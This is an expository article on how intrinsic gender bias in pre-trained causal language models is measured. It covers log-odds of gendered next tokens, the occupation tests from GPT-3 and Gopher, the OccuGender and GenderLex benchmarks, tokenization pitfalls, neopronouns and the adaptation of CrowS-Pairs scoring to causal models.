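# Intrinsic gender bias in pre-trained causal language models and how it is measured

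## Causal language models and the meaning of intrinsic gender bias

Intrinsic gender bias is a disparity between the sexes in a pre-trained language model itself, before anyone builds an application on it. For example, a model that gives "she" a much higher probability than "he" after a few words about a nurse, and does the reverse for an engineer, has learned an association between gender and occupation, most likely from its training text. Measuring such associations requires some knowledge of what these models compute and how their published versions differ.

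### From a context to a probability

A causal language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. "Causal" means that each prediction depends only on the text before it; the term does not refer to cause and effect. These models are also called "autoregressive" or "decoder-only".

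Take the context "The nurse said that". The model splits it into tokens and replaces each token with an embedding, which is a long list of numbers (a vector). A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and at each position the layers draw in information from earlier positions, so that the last vector comes to reflect the whole context. From that last vector the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Writing z for a token's score:

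P(token) = e^z(token) ÷ (the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. A chatbot picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation. To measure bias, a researcher can instead read the probabilities of "she" and "he" directly from the distribution.

During pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. This procedure treats grammatical rules and social regularities the same way. If "she" follows "The nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the training text, giving "she" a higher probability makes the model's predictions more accurate. Whether that higher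 probability is also bias depends on what it is compared with, and researchers disagree about the right comparison.

### Base, instruction-tuned and masked models

A model fresh from pre-training is a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers create an instruction-tuned model by training the base model further on requests paired with good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can run the same bias test on either. The results mean different things, however, because an instruction-tuned model's score reflects the combined effects of pre-training and later training.

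In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. Each test sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to choose one of the occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one, then averaged the sizes of those differences. An average of zero would mean that the pronoun's gender made no difference. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the average fell from 40.87% in the base model to 34.06% in the tuned one, while in Falcon 40B it fell only from 30.93% to 29.46%. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two versions. These results cover only two models and one test, but they suggest that a tuned model is a good guide to the direction of its base model's bias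 for each occupation and a poorer guide to the size of that bias. Sivakumar and colleagues think that bias-reducing examples in the tuning data probably explain the drop, but they did not test this.

Unlike causal models, masked language models fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. BERT is the best-known example. In "The nurse said that ___ was late for her shift", a masked model can use the word "her", which nearly gives the answer away. A causal model can use only "The nurse said that". Test sentences written for one kind of model can therefore measure something else in the other. The two kinds also differ enormously in size. Sivakumar and colleagues contrast the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a causal model, with the 355 million of RoBERTa-large, one of the largest masked models. Much of the early research on intrinsic bias used masked models, and its findings may not hold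 for causal ones.

### Where intrinsic bias ends and extrinsic bias begins

Extrinsic bias is a gender disparity in a model's behavior on a task it has been adapted or prompted to perform, such as sorting job applications or answering questions. In *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) distinguish intrinsic bias, which belongs to the pre-trained model's output and involves no downstream task, from extrinsic bias, which varies with the task.

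Authors differ on what counts as intrinsic bias. According to Doan and colleagues, the first intrinsic measures used only a model's internal state, which in practice meant distances between word embeddings. An early example, the Word Embedding Association Test, checks whether the vectors for words such as female names lie closer to one set of words than to another. Later researchers widened the term to include the probabilities that a model gives to tokens. Under the narrower definition, a preference for "she" after "nurse" in the model's predictions would not count as intrinsic bias.

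In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) take a broad view of intrinsic bias, defining the intrinsic task as the one the model was originally trained on. That task is filling in gaps for a masked model and predicting the next token for a causal model. This definition is more useful for causal models because next-token prediction is the only task they learn in pre-training. It still allows for embedding measures, since the model computes its predictions from those internal vectors.

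Doan and colleagues doubt that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic bias works for large models that people use through prompts, because the internal representations of most such models, especially closed commercial ones, are inaccessible. Developers can solve this problem by publishing the weights. A harder problem is that a prompted causal model also performs its task by predicting next tokens. Sivakumar and colleagues tested the same sentences in an intrinsic and a prompted condition. In the intrinsic condition, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two occupations as a continuation of plain text. In the prompted condition, they put the sentence into a multiple-choice question, with "Unknown" as a third option. The weights were identical in both conditions, and only the surrounding text changed. So for these models, intrinsic and extrinsic tests differ in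 the kind of input they use, and some tests are close to the boundary.

The word "pre-trained" can also mislead. Mackraz and colleagues refer in their abstract to intrinsic biases in pre-trained Mistral, Falcon and Llama models, but their description of the set-up specifies instruction-tuned versions. Sivakumar and colleagues likewise call a set of instruction-tuned models "our base models", although they separately test true base versions of Mistral and Falcon. It is therefore worth checking the exact name of each checkpoint (a saved, published version of a model's weights) before comparing bias figures across papers.

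### Stereotyping and unequal treatment

The measures are meant to warn of two harms. One is stereotyping, where a model portrays men and women in fixed and different ways. Doan and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for two fictitious people, describing Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". The other is unequal treatment, where a system gives people worse outcomes because of their gender. Doan and colleagues list hiring, loan approvals, legal sentencing and medical diagnosis as settings for this harm.

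A model can stereotype without treating people unequally, and the reverse is also possible. It might give "she" a much higher probability than "he" after "nurse" and still rate a male and a female applicant for a nursing job identically. Another model might show mild associations and rate the two applicants differently. Intrinsic measures capture stereotyping fairly directly, since they record the associations themselves. They are at best an early warning of unequal treatment, and are useful for that only if intrinsic bias carries over to the model in use, as Sivakumar and colleagues argue it does under prompting.

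### The Mistral, Falcon and Llama families

Three families of causal models recur in this research. The French company Mistral AI makes the Mistral models, and Meta makes Llama. The Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, makes Falcon, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

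Researchers use these families because the developers have published the weights. With the weights, they can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, inspect the vectors in every layer and rerun a test on the same model years later. A company that offers a model only as an online service can restrict users to the generated text and can replace the model without notice.

A model's weights can be public even when its training data is not. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that the base model's weights are available for download and that Mistral has provided no information on the pre-training data. Without the training text, nobody outside the company can check whether a model's tendency to predict "she" after "nurse" matches the text it learned from or exaggerates the pattern there.

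Sivakumar and colleagues tested two base checkpoints, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Falcon 40B. For Llama 3 8B and 70B, they report results from instruction-tuned versions. Some of their tables label the Mistral model "Mistral 3 7B", but it does not belong to the newer Mistral 3 family.

In December 2025 Mistral (2025) published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, along with the smaller Ministral 3 models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each Ministral size comes as a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. The list of checkpoints in Mistral's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512* distinguishes "base pre-trained" from "instruct post-trained" models. The Ministral base models were made in a more complicated way than Mistral 7B, however. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes repeatedly pruning a model and then continuing its training with distillation,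 in which a smaller model learns to match the outputs of a larger one. A gender association in a Ministral base model may therefore come partly from the larger model.

The largest new releases do not clearly include a base version. In October 2026 Mistral opened the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model of one trillion parameters, after three further weeks of reinforcement learning. Mistral's model list names a base version for Large 3 and for each Ministral 3 size, but has only one general entry for Large 4. Meta also released an open-weight model that month, though not a Llama model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters with additional safety post-training, and mentions no base version. In the same month, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a Falcon model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic.

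Most published bias measurements are of models older than any of these. Even Sivakumar and colleagues, writing in 2025, used models from 2023 and 2024. Their figures describe those checkpoints, and a newer model from the same company, trained on different text with a different method, needs its own measurement.

### Kinds of measure, and the log-odds

Researchers look for intrinsic gender bias in three ways. They compare the probabilities a model gives to a female and a male word in the same context, or to two sentences that differ only in such a word. They run pronoun tests, which use the model's probabilities to show which of two people in a sentence it links to a pronoun. They also examine the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes between input and output, for patterns that encode gender.

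Many of the probability measures use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" a model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" a probability of 0.10. Then:

log-odds = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Zero means the two words are equally probable, a positive figure means the model leans female, and a negative one means it leans male. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. If the two probabilities changed places, a plain ratio of 3 would become 0.33, which looks closer to 1, whereas the log-odds would go from 1.10 to −1.10. Raising e to the power of the log-odds gives the ratio again. For example, e^1.10 is about 3, so "she" has three quarters of the two pronouns' combined probability. Some measures use the opposite sign, such as the occupation scores of Sivakumar and colleagues, which are positive when an occupation leans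 male.

Log-odds also equal the model's raw score for "she" minus its raw score for "he", because both probabilities come from the same softmax and the sum over the vocabulary cancels. This helps when comparing contexts, which differ greatly in how likely they make any pronoun, but it also hides how likely the two pronouns are. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same log-odds of 1.10, even though the model would produce one of the two pronouns only four times in a thousand in that context. Log-odds are easier to interpret when reported with the two probabilities.

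## The probability of the next gendered word

The simplest measure of intrinsic bias needs only one prediction at a time. A researcher writes a context that stops just before a gendered word, such as "The plumber said that", and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Add up the probabilities of the male forms ("he", "He" and so on), and do the same for the female forms.
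2. Calculate the log-odds of the female total against the male total.
3. Put other occupations into the same template (the wording around the occupation), then repeat with other templates.
4. Average over occupations and templates.

Here is an invented example. After "The plumber said that", a model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" a probability of 0.06. Then:

male share = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.06) ≈ 83%

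log-odds = ln(0.06 ÷ 0.30) = ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61

Both figures express the same five-to-one ratio, and both leave out the probability of other words. The two pronouns have a combined probability of only 0.36, so the remaining 64% lies on words such as "the", "it" and "they". To get the male share, the researcher divides by the total for the chosen words alone. This step, called renormalizing, makes the shares of those words add up to 100%.

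If "they" has 0.24 of the remaining 0.64, then "he" has 50% of the probability shared by the three pronouns, "they" 40% and "she" 10%, and the same prediction looks much less male. A second model might give "they" 0.54, "he" 0.05 and "she" 0.01. Its male share is again 83% and its log-odds are again −1.61, but it would write "they" nine times as often as "he" and "she" combined.

Renormalizing hides even more when the gendered words hardly fit the context. In one test, *Bias in Language Models* (2024) uses the context "{occupation} is" and adds up the probabilities of eleven male words and of eleven female words, including "his", "himselves", "girls" and "femininities". It then scales the two totals to sum to one. Few of these words could naturally follow "accountant is", so the percentages are probably based on a very small share of the model's total probability.

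### The occupation test in the GPT-3 paper

For large causal models, the test goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model contexts of the form "The {occupation} was a" for 388 occupations. Because the context ends in "a", they compared the probabilities of nouns and adjectives such as "man" and "male" with those of "woman" and "female", rather than using pronouns. For 83% of the occupations, a male word was more probable than a female one. Legislator, banker, professor emeritus, mason, millwright and sheriff leaned heavily male, while midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female.

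Their summary score is the average of the log-odds over all n occupations:

average bias = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of log( P(female | context) ÷ P(male | context) )

The average log ratio of female to male words was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as probable as female words. Changing the context to "The competent {occupation} was a" moved the average to −2.14, a ratio of about eight and a half. "The incompetent {occupation} was a" gave −1.15, almost the same as no adjective, so the shift comes from the word "competent" and not simply from adding an adjective.

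Because the average keeps the plus and minus signs, it mainly measures an overall lean toward men. A model with log-odds of +2 for nurse and −2 for plumber would average zero, despite a strong stereotype about both jobs. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that for DeepMind's Gopher model, 34.2% of occupations leaned female, by 0.52 on average, and the rest leaned male, by 0.74. The overall average is about −0.31 with the signs kept and about 0.66 with them dropped. The second figure is closer to what people usually mean by occupational bias.

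Other developers reused the GPT-3 formula. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports an average of −0.77 for its model, compared with −1.11 for GPT-3. The comparison is shaky because the Megatron-Turing test used four words ("male", "man", "female" and "woman"), while the GPT-3 paper gives only examples of the words it used. The choice of words affects the result, as in the Gopher tests, where measured bias was much lower with "male" and "female" alone than with a longer list.

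### OccuGender

With a single template, it is unclear whether the occupation or the surrounding wording produced the score. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, built a benchmark called OccuGender to separate the two. "Causally" in the title refers to cause and effect, unlike "causal" in "causal language model".

Benchmarks made of hand-written sentences have a flaw that appears in StereoSet, a collection of such sentences. One item begins "She was confident in" and offers the candidate words "herself", "himself" and "themselves". The item is supposed to test a stereotype about confidence and fear, but the model can predict "herself" from "She". The writer's intention to describe a woman shaped both the stereotype and the wording, so it is a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association.

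The remedy is to choose the jobs and the templates separately and combine every job with every template. The effect of a job on the predicted gender is then a plain average:

P(gender | do(job)) ≈ (1 ÷ 50) × the sum over 50 templates of P(gender | job, template)

The notation do(job) means that the researcher sets the job instead of observing which jobs occur with which wording. Since every job appears in the same 50 templates, a difference between two jobs' results cannot come from different templates.

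Averaging over templates does not remove a gender bias that the templates share. Chen and colleagues noticed that models tended to associate the active voice, as in "he/she/they gave me suggestions", with men. If many templates make "he" more likely, the male share rises for every job, and the average score includes that increase unless the researcher subtracts the result of a control prompt. The templates are also a narrow sample, because ChatGPT wrote them from two example prompts.

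Chen and colleagues set five requirements for a sound benchmark. The first is that jobs and templates should be separate. The second is that labels should be objective, so they took their jobs from 2021 US employment statistics instead of asking people which jobs seem male or female. Third, the model should predict gender from the job, not the job from gender, because only a handful of words express gender while a soldier can be described in many ways. Fourth, the benchmark should cover both explicit bias, where the model's output states a stereotype, and implicit bias, where the output only assumes one. Fifth, it should include non-binary people.

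The benchmark has 20 female-dominated jobs, in which women hold 89.2% of positions on average, and 20 male-dominated jobs, in which men hold 94.4%. Half of the templates are direct requests for a gender, such as an instruction to picture a person with the job and name the person's gender in one word. The others are requests for an anecdote, with the answer already begun by a sentence such as "I recently met a [JOB].", after which a pronoun is a natural next word. Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of the words in each of three groups, which are male, female and what they call "diverse" ("neutral", "nonbinary", "non-binary", "they" and "them"). For a word of several tokens, they multiply the token probabilities. They then renormalize the three totals to add up to 100%.

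The current version of the paper tests models from 2023 and 2024. For Llama and Mistral, the shares that match the majority gender of the job are:

| Model | Female share, female-dominated jobs (direct) | Male share, male-dominated jobs (direct) | Female share, female-dominated jobs (anecdote) | Male share, male-dominated jobs (anecdote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 54.1% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 89.6% |
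| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 73.5% | 91.3% | 60.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 54.4% | 84.4% | 55.3% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 85.3% | 96.2% | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 83.3% | 97.1% | 64.5% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 85.7% | 86.1% | 81.1% | 88.7% |

All three base models lean further toward men in male-dominated jobs than toward women in female-dominated ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the female associations are weaker, but the figures also fit equally strong stereotypes combined with a general male lean. For the base version of Llama 3 8B under direct questions, the average shares correspond to log-odds of about +0.21 for female-dominated jobs and −1.76 for male-dominated ones, which is equivalent to an overall male lean of 0.78 and a stereotype of 0.98 in either direction. A male lean in next-word tests also need not appear in longer text. In *Analyzing Occupational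 Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that in stories by the base model OLMo 3, the share of women exceeded US job statistics for nearly all of 84 occupations.

In the OccuGender results, instruction tuning raised the female share for female-dominated jobs in all three models, most in Llama 3. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning amplifies bias, but the results for male-dominated jobs are mixed. Sivakumar and colleagues used a different test and found that a tuned Mistral was less biased than its base version, so the effect of tuning seems to depend on the test.

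The results for tuned Mistral also depend heavily on which words are in the denominator. Under direct questions about male-dominated jobs, its male share fell from 97.1% to 86.1%, its female share fell from 2.7% to 0.4%, and its "diverse" share rose from 0.2% to 13.6%. The model looks less male-leaning when all three shares are counted, but more male-leaning when only male and female words are compared, because the log-odds of a female word over a male one fell from about −3.6 to −5.4.

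### GenderLex and the calibration of pronoun probabilities

A causal model predicts a pronoun using only the text before it, so the pronoun's position affects how much evidence the model has. GenderLex, a set of 838 sentences, each with a male and a female version, puts the pronoun last, as in "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him". ChatGPT drafted the sentences and human annotators corrected them.

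Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, used GenderLex to test whether models' pronoun probabilities are well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the proportion of correct predictions:

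ECE = the sum over bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a bin has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, it contributes 0.20 multiplied by its share of the predictions. Zero is perfect. Sabir and colleagues add a version that separates the predictions by the pronoun that the model favors:

Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE for male predictions + ECE for female predictions)

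A sentence about a lawyer doesn't determine whether "him" or "her" is correct, so measuring accuracy requires a label from outside the sentence. Sabir and colleagues asked three people and an expert which version of each sentence is more biased, and used the majority's answer as the correct label. A prediction therefore counts as accurate when it matches a human stereotype, and a model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it agrees with those stereotypes. The annotators agreed only moderately on GenderLex, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

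The results for the six models are:

| Model | Gender-ECE | Male predictions | Female predictions | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.106 | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.107 | 0.052 | 0.162 | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 72.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.149 | 0.081 | 0.217 | 60.5% |
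| Gemma-2-9B | 0.267 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 61.7% |

Sabir and colleagues describe GPT-J as the best calibrated and fairest model here, and Gemma-2 as the worst. This is misleading as a ranking of bias, because ECE does not distinguish a model with no stereotypes from one with extreme ones. A model that always gave the two pronouns equal probability, and chose between them at random, would be 50% confident and match the labels about half the time, giving it an ECE near zero. A model that followed every human stereotype with complete confidence would also have an ECE of zero.

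The agreement column is closer to a bias score, with Llama-3.1 matching the stereotypes most often and Falcon3 least often. But a biased model can also have low agreement. When Sabir and colleagues split the GenderLex sentences by human label, Gemma-2 had an ECE of 0.056 on those labeled male and 0.901 on those labeled female. It apparently favored the male pronoun with high confidence whatever the sentence described, which lowers agreement with the labels.

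The same split weakens the paper's conclusion that most models are less well calibrated on female pronouns. On GenderLex, three of the six models had a higher error on sentences labeled female, one of them by only 0.004, and the other three had a higher error on sentences labeled male.

Sabir and colleagues also adjusted the models' confidence with a standard statistical correction, using sentences from another benchmark, WinoBias. Calibration error fell to about a third of its previous level, and Llama-3.1's agreement with human stereotypes rose from 65.8% to 74.9%. They say such adjustments do not reduce bias. Calibration helps people decide how far to trust a model's probabilities, but it requires a correct answer, and in a gender test someone has to decide what that answer is.

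### Capital letters, spaces and split words

All of these scores require the researcher to find the right tokens. In most vocabularies the space before a word is part of the token, so "he" with a leading space and "he" without one are different tokens with different probabilities. The capitalized forms are separate tokens too, which makes four for each pronoun. After "The plumber said that", most of the relevant probability is on the lower-case forms with a leading space, while after a full stop it is on "He" and "She". If the context ends in a stray space, the model has to continue with a token that lacks one, and the probability of the usual forms of both pronouns may fall almost to zero.

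The safest approach is to add up the probabilities of all the variants of a gendered word. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) did this for base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They summed over "female" and "she", and over "male" and "he", with and without capitals and leading spaces, then subtracted the log-odds for a control prompt. They left instruction-tuned models out of this part of the study because those models gave the tokens negligible probability at that position. They suggest this is likely due to the chat format, in which the models predict markers of structure and speaker.

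Negligible probabilities can still produce a score that suggests high confidence, because renormalized shares, like those in OccuGender, add up to 100% however small the underlying totals are. A common safeguard against dividing by zero can introduce a different error. Chen, West and Gonen add 10⁻¹⁰ to each total, which has little effect at ordinary probabilities. For totals of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹², however, it would shrink the log-odds from 2.30 to 0.09 and make a tenfold difference look like near-equality.

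English grammar also complicates the comparison, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". After "The legal case was won by", the probability of "her" includes continuations such as "her team", while the probability of "him" does not include "his team". The model receives only the words before the pronoun, so its probabilities also cover sentences that continue after it. Comparing "her" with "him" alone, as Sabir and colleagues' formula does, therefore inflates the female total in sentences of this kind. Adding "his" to the male total and "hers" to the female total makes the comparison fairer.

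Probabilities are harder to calculate for words of several tokens. The usual method, which OccuGender follows, is to multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), Oh and Schuler prove that this can give word probabilities that sum to more than one. In their example, "I was a matron in France", the model splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". The probability of "mat" includes all the cases in which the word continues, so the method can never give "matron" a higher probability than "mat", even though "I was a mat" is absurd.

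Their correction charges each word for ending where it does:

corrected P(word) = P(word) × P(a new word starts after it) ÷ P(a new word starts before it)

Oh and Schuler studied reading times, not gender, but the formula shows when the problem matters for a gender test. In log-odds for "she" against "he", the last term cancels because the context is the same. The correction then depends only on the chance that each pronoun is a complete word, which should be high for both, so it is probably small. It could be larger for word lists. If a tokenizer splits "himself" into "him" and "self", the probability of "him" already includes that of "himself", so a list with both words counts "himself" twice.

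### Singular "they" and neopronouns

Measures that use only "he" and "she" cannot account for non-binary people, and adding "they" does not easily fix this. As *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) points out, the word is both singular and plural. After "The plumber said that", a model may predict "they" for the plumber, the plumber's customers or a group mentioned later in the sentence, and the next-token probability combines all of these uses. Even when "they" refers to the plumber, it may mean that the plumber is non-binary or that the plumber's gender is unknown.

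Researchers have dealt with this in incompatible ways. OccuGender counts "they" in its "diverse" group, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge mixes non-binary and unknown gender. The rise in tuned Mistral's "diverse" share may therefore come more from using "they" for people of unknown gender than from referring to non-binary people. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) compares eleven sets of pronouns in generated text, but leaves singular "they" out of its occupation score because most models produce it so often that it would skew the results.

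Neopronouns, newer sets such as xe/xem/xyr, are very rare. Most tokenizers build their vocabularies with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the pieces of text that most often occur side by side, so rare words tend to stay split into several tokens. In *Tokenization Matters* (2023), Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues found an average of 1.20 tokens per word for the forms of "he" and "she", against 1.87 for neopronouns. "Xe" is a single token, but "xem" splits into "x" and "em", which also occur in many unrelated words.

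A low probability for "xe" after an occupation is weak evidence of bias, because the model would give any rare word a low probability. A more informative test is to state a person's pronouns and then check whether the model uses them. *Tokenization Matters* takes its sentences mainly from the dataset behind *MISGENDERED* (2023). In one, the model is given Casey's pronouns and then completes a sentence about a fan who asked Casey for an autograph. The model chooses from a list of pronouns in the same grammatical form, so "him" is compared with "her" and "xem" but not with "he". *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) describes a similar design for "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

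Ovalle and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of causal models with public weights. The 1.4-billion-parameter version chose the right form 78.46% of the time for "he", 66.56% for "she" and 0.26% for "xe". Two further tests suggest that the model did not treat "xe" as a pronoun. It chose the wrong grammatical form of "xe" in 76% of cases, compared with less than 4% for "he" and "she". In 92.77% of cases, it preferred a sentence with a word such as "the" or "these" wrongly placed before the neopronoun.

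Part of the failure comes from splitting neopronouns into multiple tokens. Ovalle and colleagues gave each neopronoun form its own token and trained models further on text that contained them. The best result was 58.4% correct, compared with 14.1% after further training with the ordinary tokenizer. *MISGENDERED* also reports some improvement when the prompt includes a few examples of the pronouns in use, without new tokens or training. At least part of a low score therefore reflects unfamiliarity that a model can partly overcome from context.

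## The probability of whole sentences

A next-word test needs a context that stops just before a gendered word. Many bias benchmarks instead compare the complete sentences in a minimal pair, such as "He was a carpenter" and "She was a carpenter". The model assigns a probability to each sentence, and the researcher records which sentence is more probable.

A causal model builds up that probability token by token. By the chain rule, the probability of a sentence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

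P(He was a carpenter) = P(He) × P(was | He) × P(a | He was) × P(carpenter | He was a)

The vertical bar means "given". Products like this quickly become extremely small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The total is the sentence's log-likelihood:

log P(sentence) = the sum over all tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens)

One pass through the model gives every term in the sum. The score for the pair is the log-likelihood of one sentence minus that of the other. The terms for words before the gendered word cancel because the sentences are identical up to that point, so the score depends only on the gendered word and the words after it.

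The first word needs a context too. In many models, a special token marks the start of a text, and P(He) is the probability of "He" straight after that token. A program that starts scoring at the sentence's second token leaves out P(He), which changes the result whenever the two sentences begin differently.

### Summing and averaging over tokens

The sum of the tokens' log probabilities is the log probability of the whole sentence, so every extra token lowers it. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing words that split into several tokens. Others compare perplexity, which is e raised to minus that average, so a lower perplexity means that the tokens are more probable on average.

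If both sentences have the same number of tokens, averaging makes the gap smaller but does not change which sentence scores higher. With different lengths, it can reverse the result. Suppose a male sentence has five tokens and a log-likelihood of −20, while the female version has six tokens and −21. The male sentence has the higher sum, but the female sentence has the higher average, −3.5 against −4.0. This can easily happen when the tokenizer splits a word, because the later fragments of a long word are often almost certain once the first has appeared, so they raise the average without making the sentence more probable.

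### Why the masked-model score does not carry over

The best-known set of minimal pairs was written for masked models. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, wanted to stop common words from deciding the result. One of their examples compares "John ran into his old football friend" with the same sentence about Shaniqua. A model may prefer the first simply because "John" is a more common name. They therefore left the names and pronouns visible and scored only the words that the two sentences share. The program hides one shared word at a time, records the log-probability that the model gives to it, and adds up the results:

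score = the sum over shared words of log P(shared word | all other words in the sentence)

This is a pseudo-log-likelihood. Each term depends on words to the right as well as the left, so the terms do not add up to the log-probability of the sentence.

A causal model cannot calculate these terms directly, because it predicts each word only from the words before it. In one pair from the dataset, an important discovery is described as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other version has "male" instead. Every shared word except "astrophysicist" comes before "female" or "male", so a causal model gives those words the same probabilities in both versions. In principle, a researcher could divide the probability of the sentence by the overall probability of "female" appearing in that position, but this would require adding up the probabilities of every possible sentence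 with "female" there. Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to estimate such quantities reliably for causal models, and left the problem to later work.

Most people who use the dataset with causal models skip the conditioning and compare the probabilities of the full sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon software library that does this. The method is simple, but it brings back the effect of word frequency that the original score was meant to remove. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) dropped the pseudo-log-likelihood even for masked models because they doubted its calibration. They scored only the words that differ, which also favours common words.

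### General preference and association

The effect of word frequency is easy to see in the carpenter pair. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives these probabilities:

- P(He) = 0.010 and P(She) = 0.005 at the start of the sentence
- P(carpenter) = 0.0004 after "He was a" and 0.0001 after "She was a"

Suppose also that "was" and "a" are equally probable after either pronoun, so that they cancel. Then:

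log P(He was a carpenter) − log P(She was a carpenter) = ln(0.010 ÷ 0.005) + ln(0.0004 ÷ 0.0001) = 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08

The model's general preference for "he" as an opening word contributes 0.69 to the difference in log probability, and its association of carpentry with men contributes 1.39. Together they make the male sentence eight times as probable, but the carpentry association accounts for only a factor of four.

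The general preference adds 0.69 to every pair of this form, whatever the occupation. Suppose that "nurse" has a probability of 0.0003 after "He was a" and 0.0005 after "She was a". The association is now ln(0.0003 ÷ 0.0005) = −0.51, which leans female, but the total is 0.69 − 0.51 = 0.18. The model therefore gives "He was a nurse" the higher probability, and the test records an anti-stereotypical choice even though the model associates nursing with women.

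The effect over a whole benchmark depends on its mix of occupations. If half are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, a model whose associations are all weaker than 0.69 will choose "he" every time, so it will match the stereotype in exactly half the pairs and appear unbiased. If all the occupations are stereotypically male, the same model will match the stereotype in every pair.

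One Italian test has this second problem. Ruzzetti, Onorati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models for the Italian Language*, chose 171 occupations in which men predominate. They counted how often a model gave a male word a higher probability than a female one in a sentence about who the profession is for. The male word had the higher probability for 86% of the occupations in LLaMA-7B and 98.8% in LLaMA-13B. A model that associated no occupation with either gender, but always gave the Italian for "man" a slightly higher probability, would score 100%. The study did account for the rarity of feminine job titles in Italian, such as "ingegnera" (a female engineer), by adding together the results for the masculine and feminine titles.

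In about 85% of the whole CrowS-Pairs dataset, the stereotyping sentence is the one about the disadvantaged group. If the gender pairs follow that pattern, most of their stereotyping sentences are about women, and a model's general preference for male words lowers its score rather than raising it.

When the gendered word opens the sentence, a researcher can remove the general preference by leaving out that word's term. In the astrophysicist pair, the stereotype comes before the gendered word and affects the probability of "female", so leaving out that term would discard most of what the pair is supposed to test. The researcher can instead estimate the general preference from control prompts and subtract it.

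### How CrowS-Pairs was made

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of English sentences covering nine kinds of bias, and 262 of the pairs concern gender. Workers in the United States wrote them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each pair, a worker wrote a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that identified the group. Five other workers checked each pair. A pair was kept if at least three of the six people, including the writer, agreed that it was valid and that only the group had changed. This check removed 490 of the original 2,000 pairs, and the researchers removed two more.

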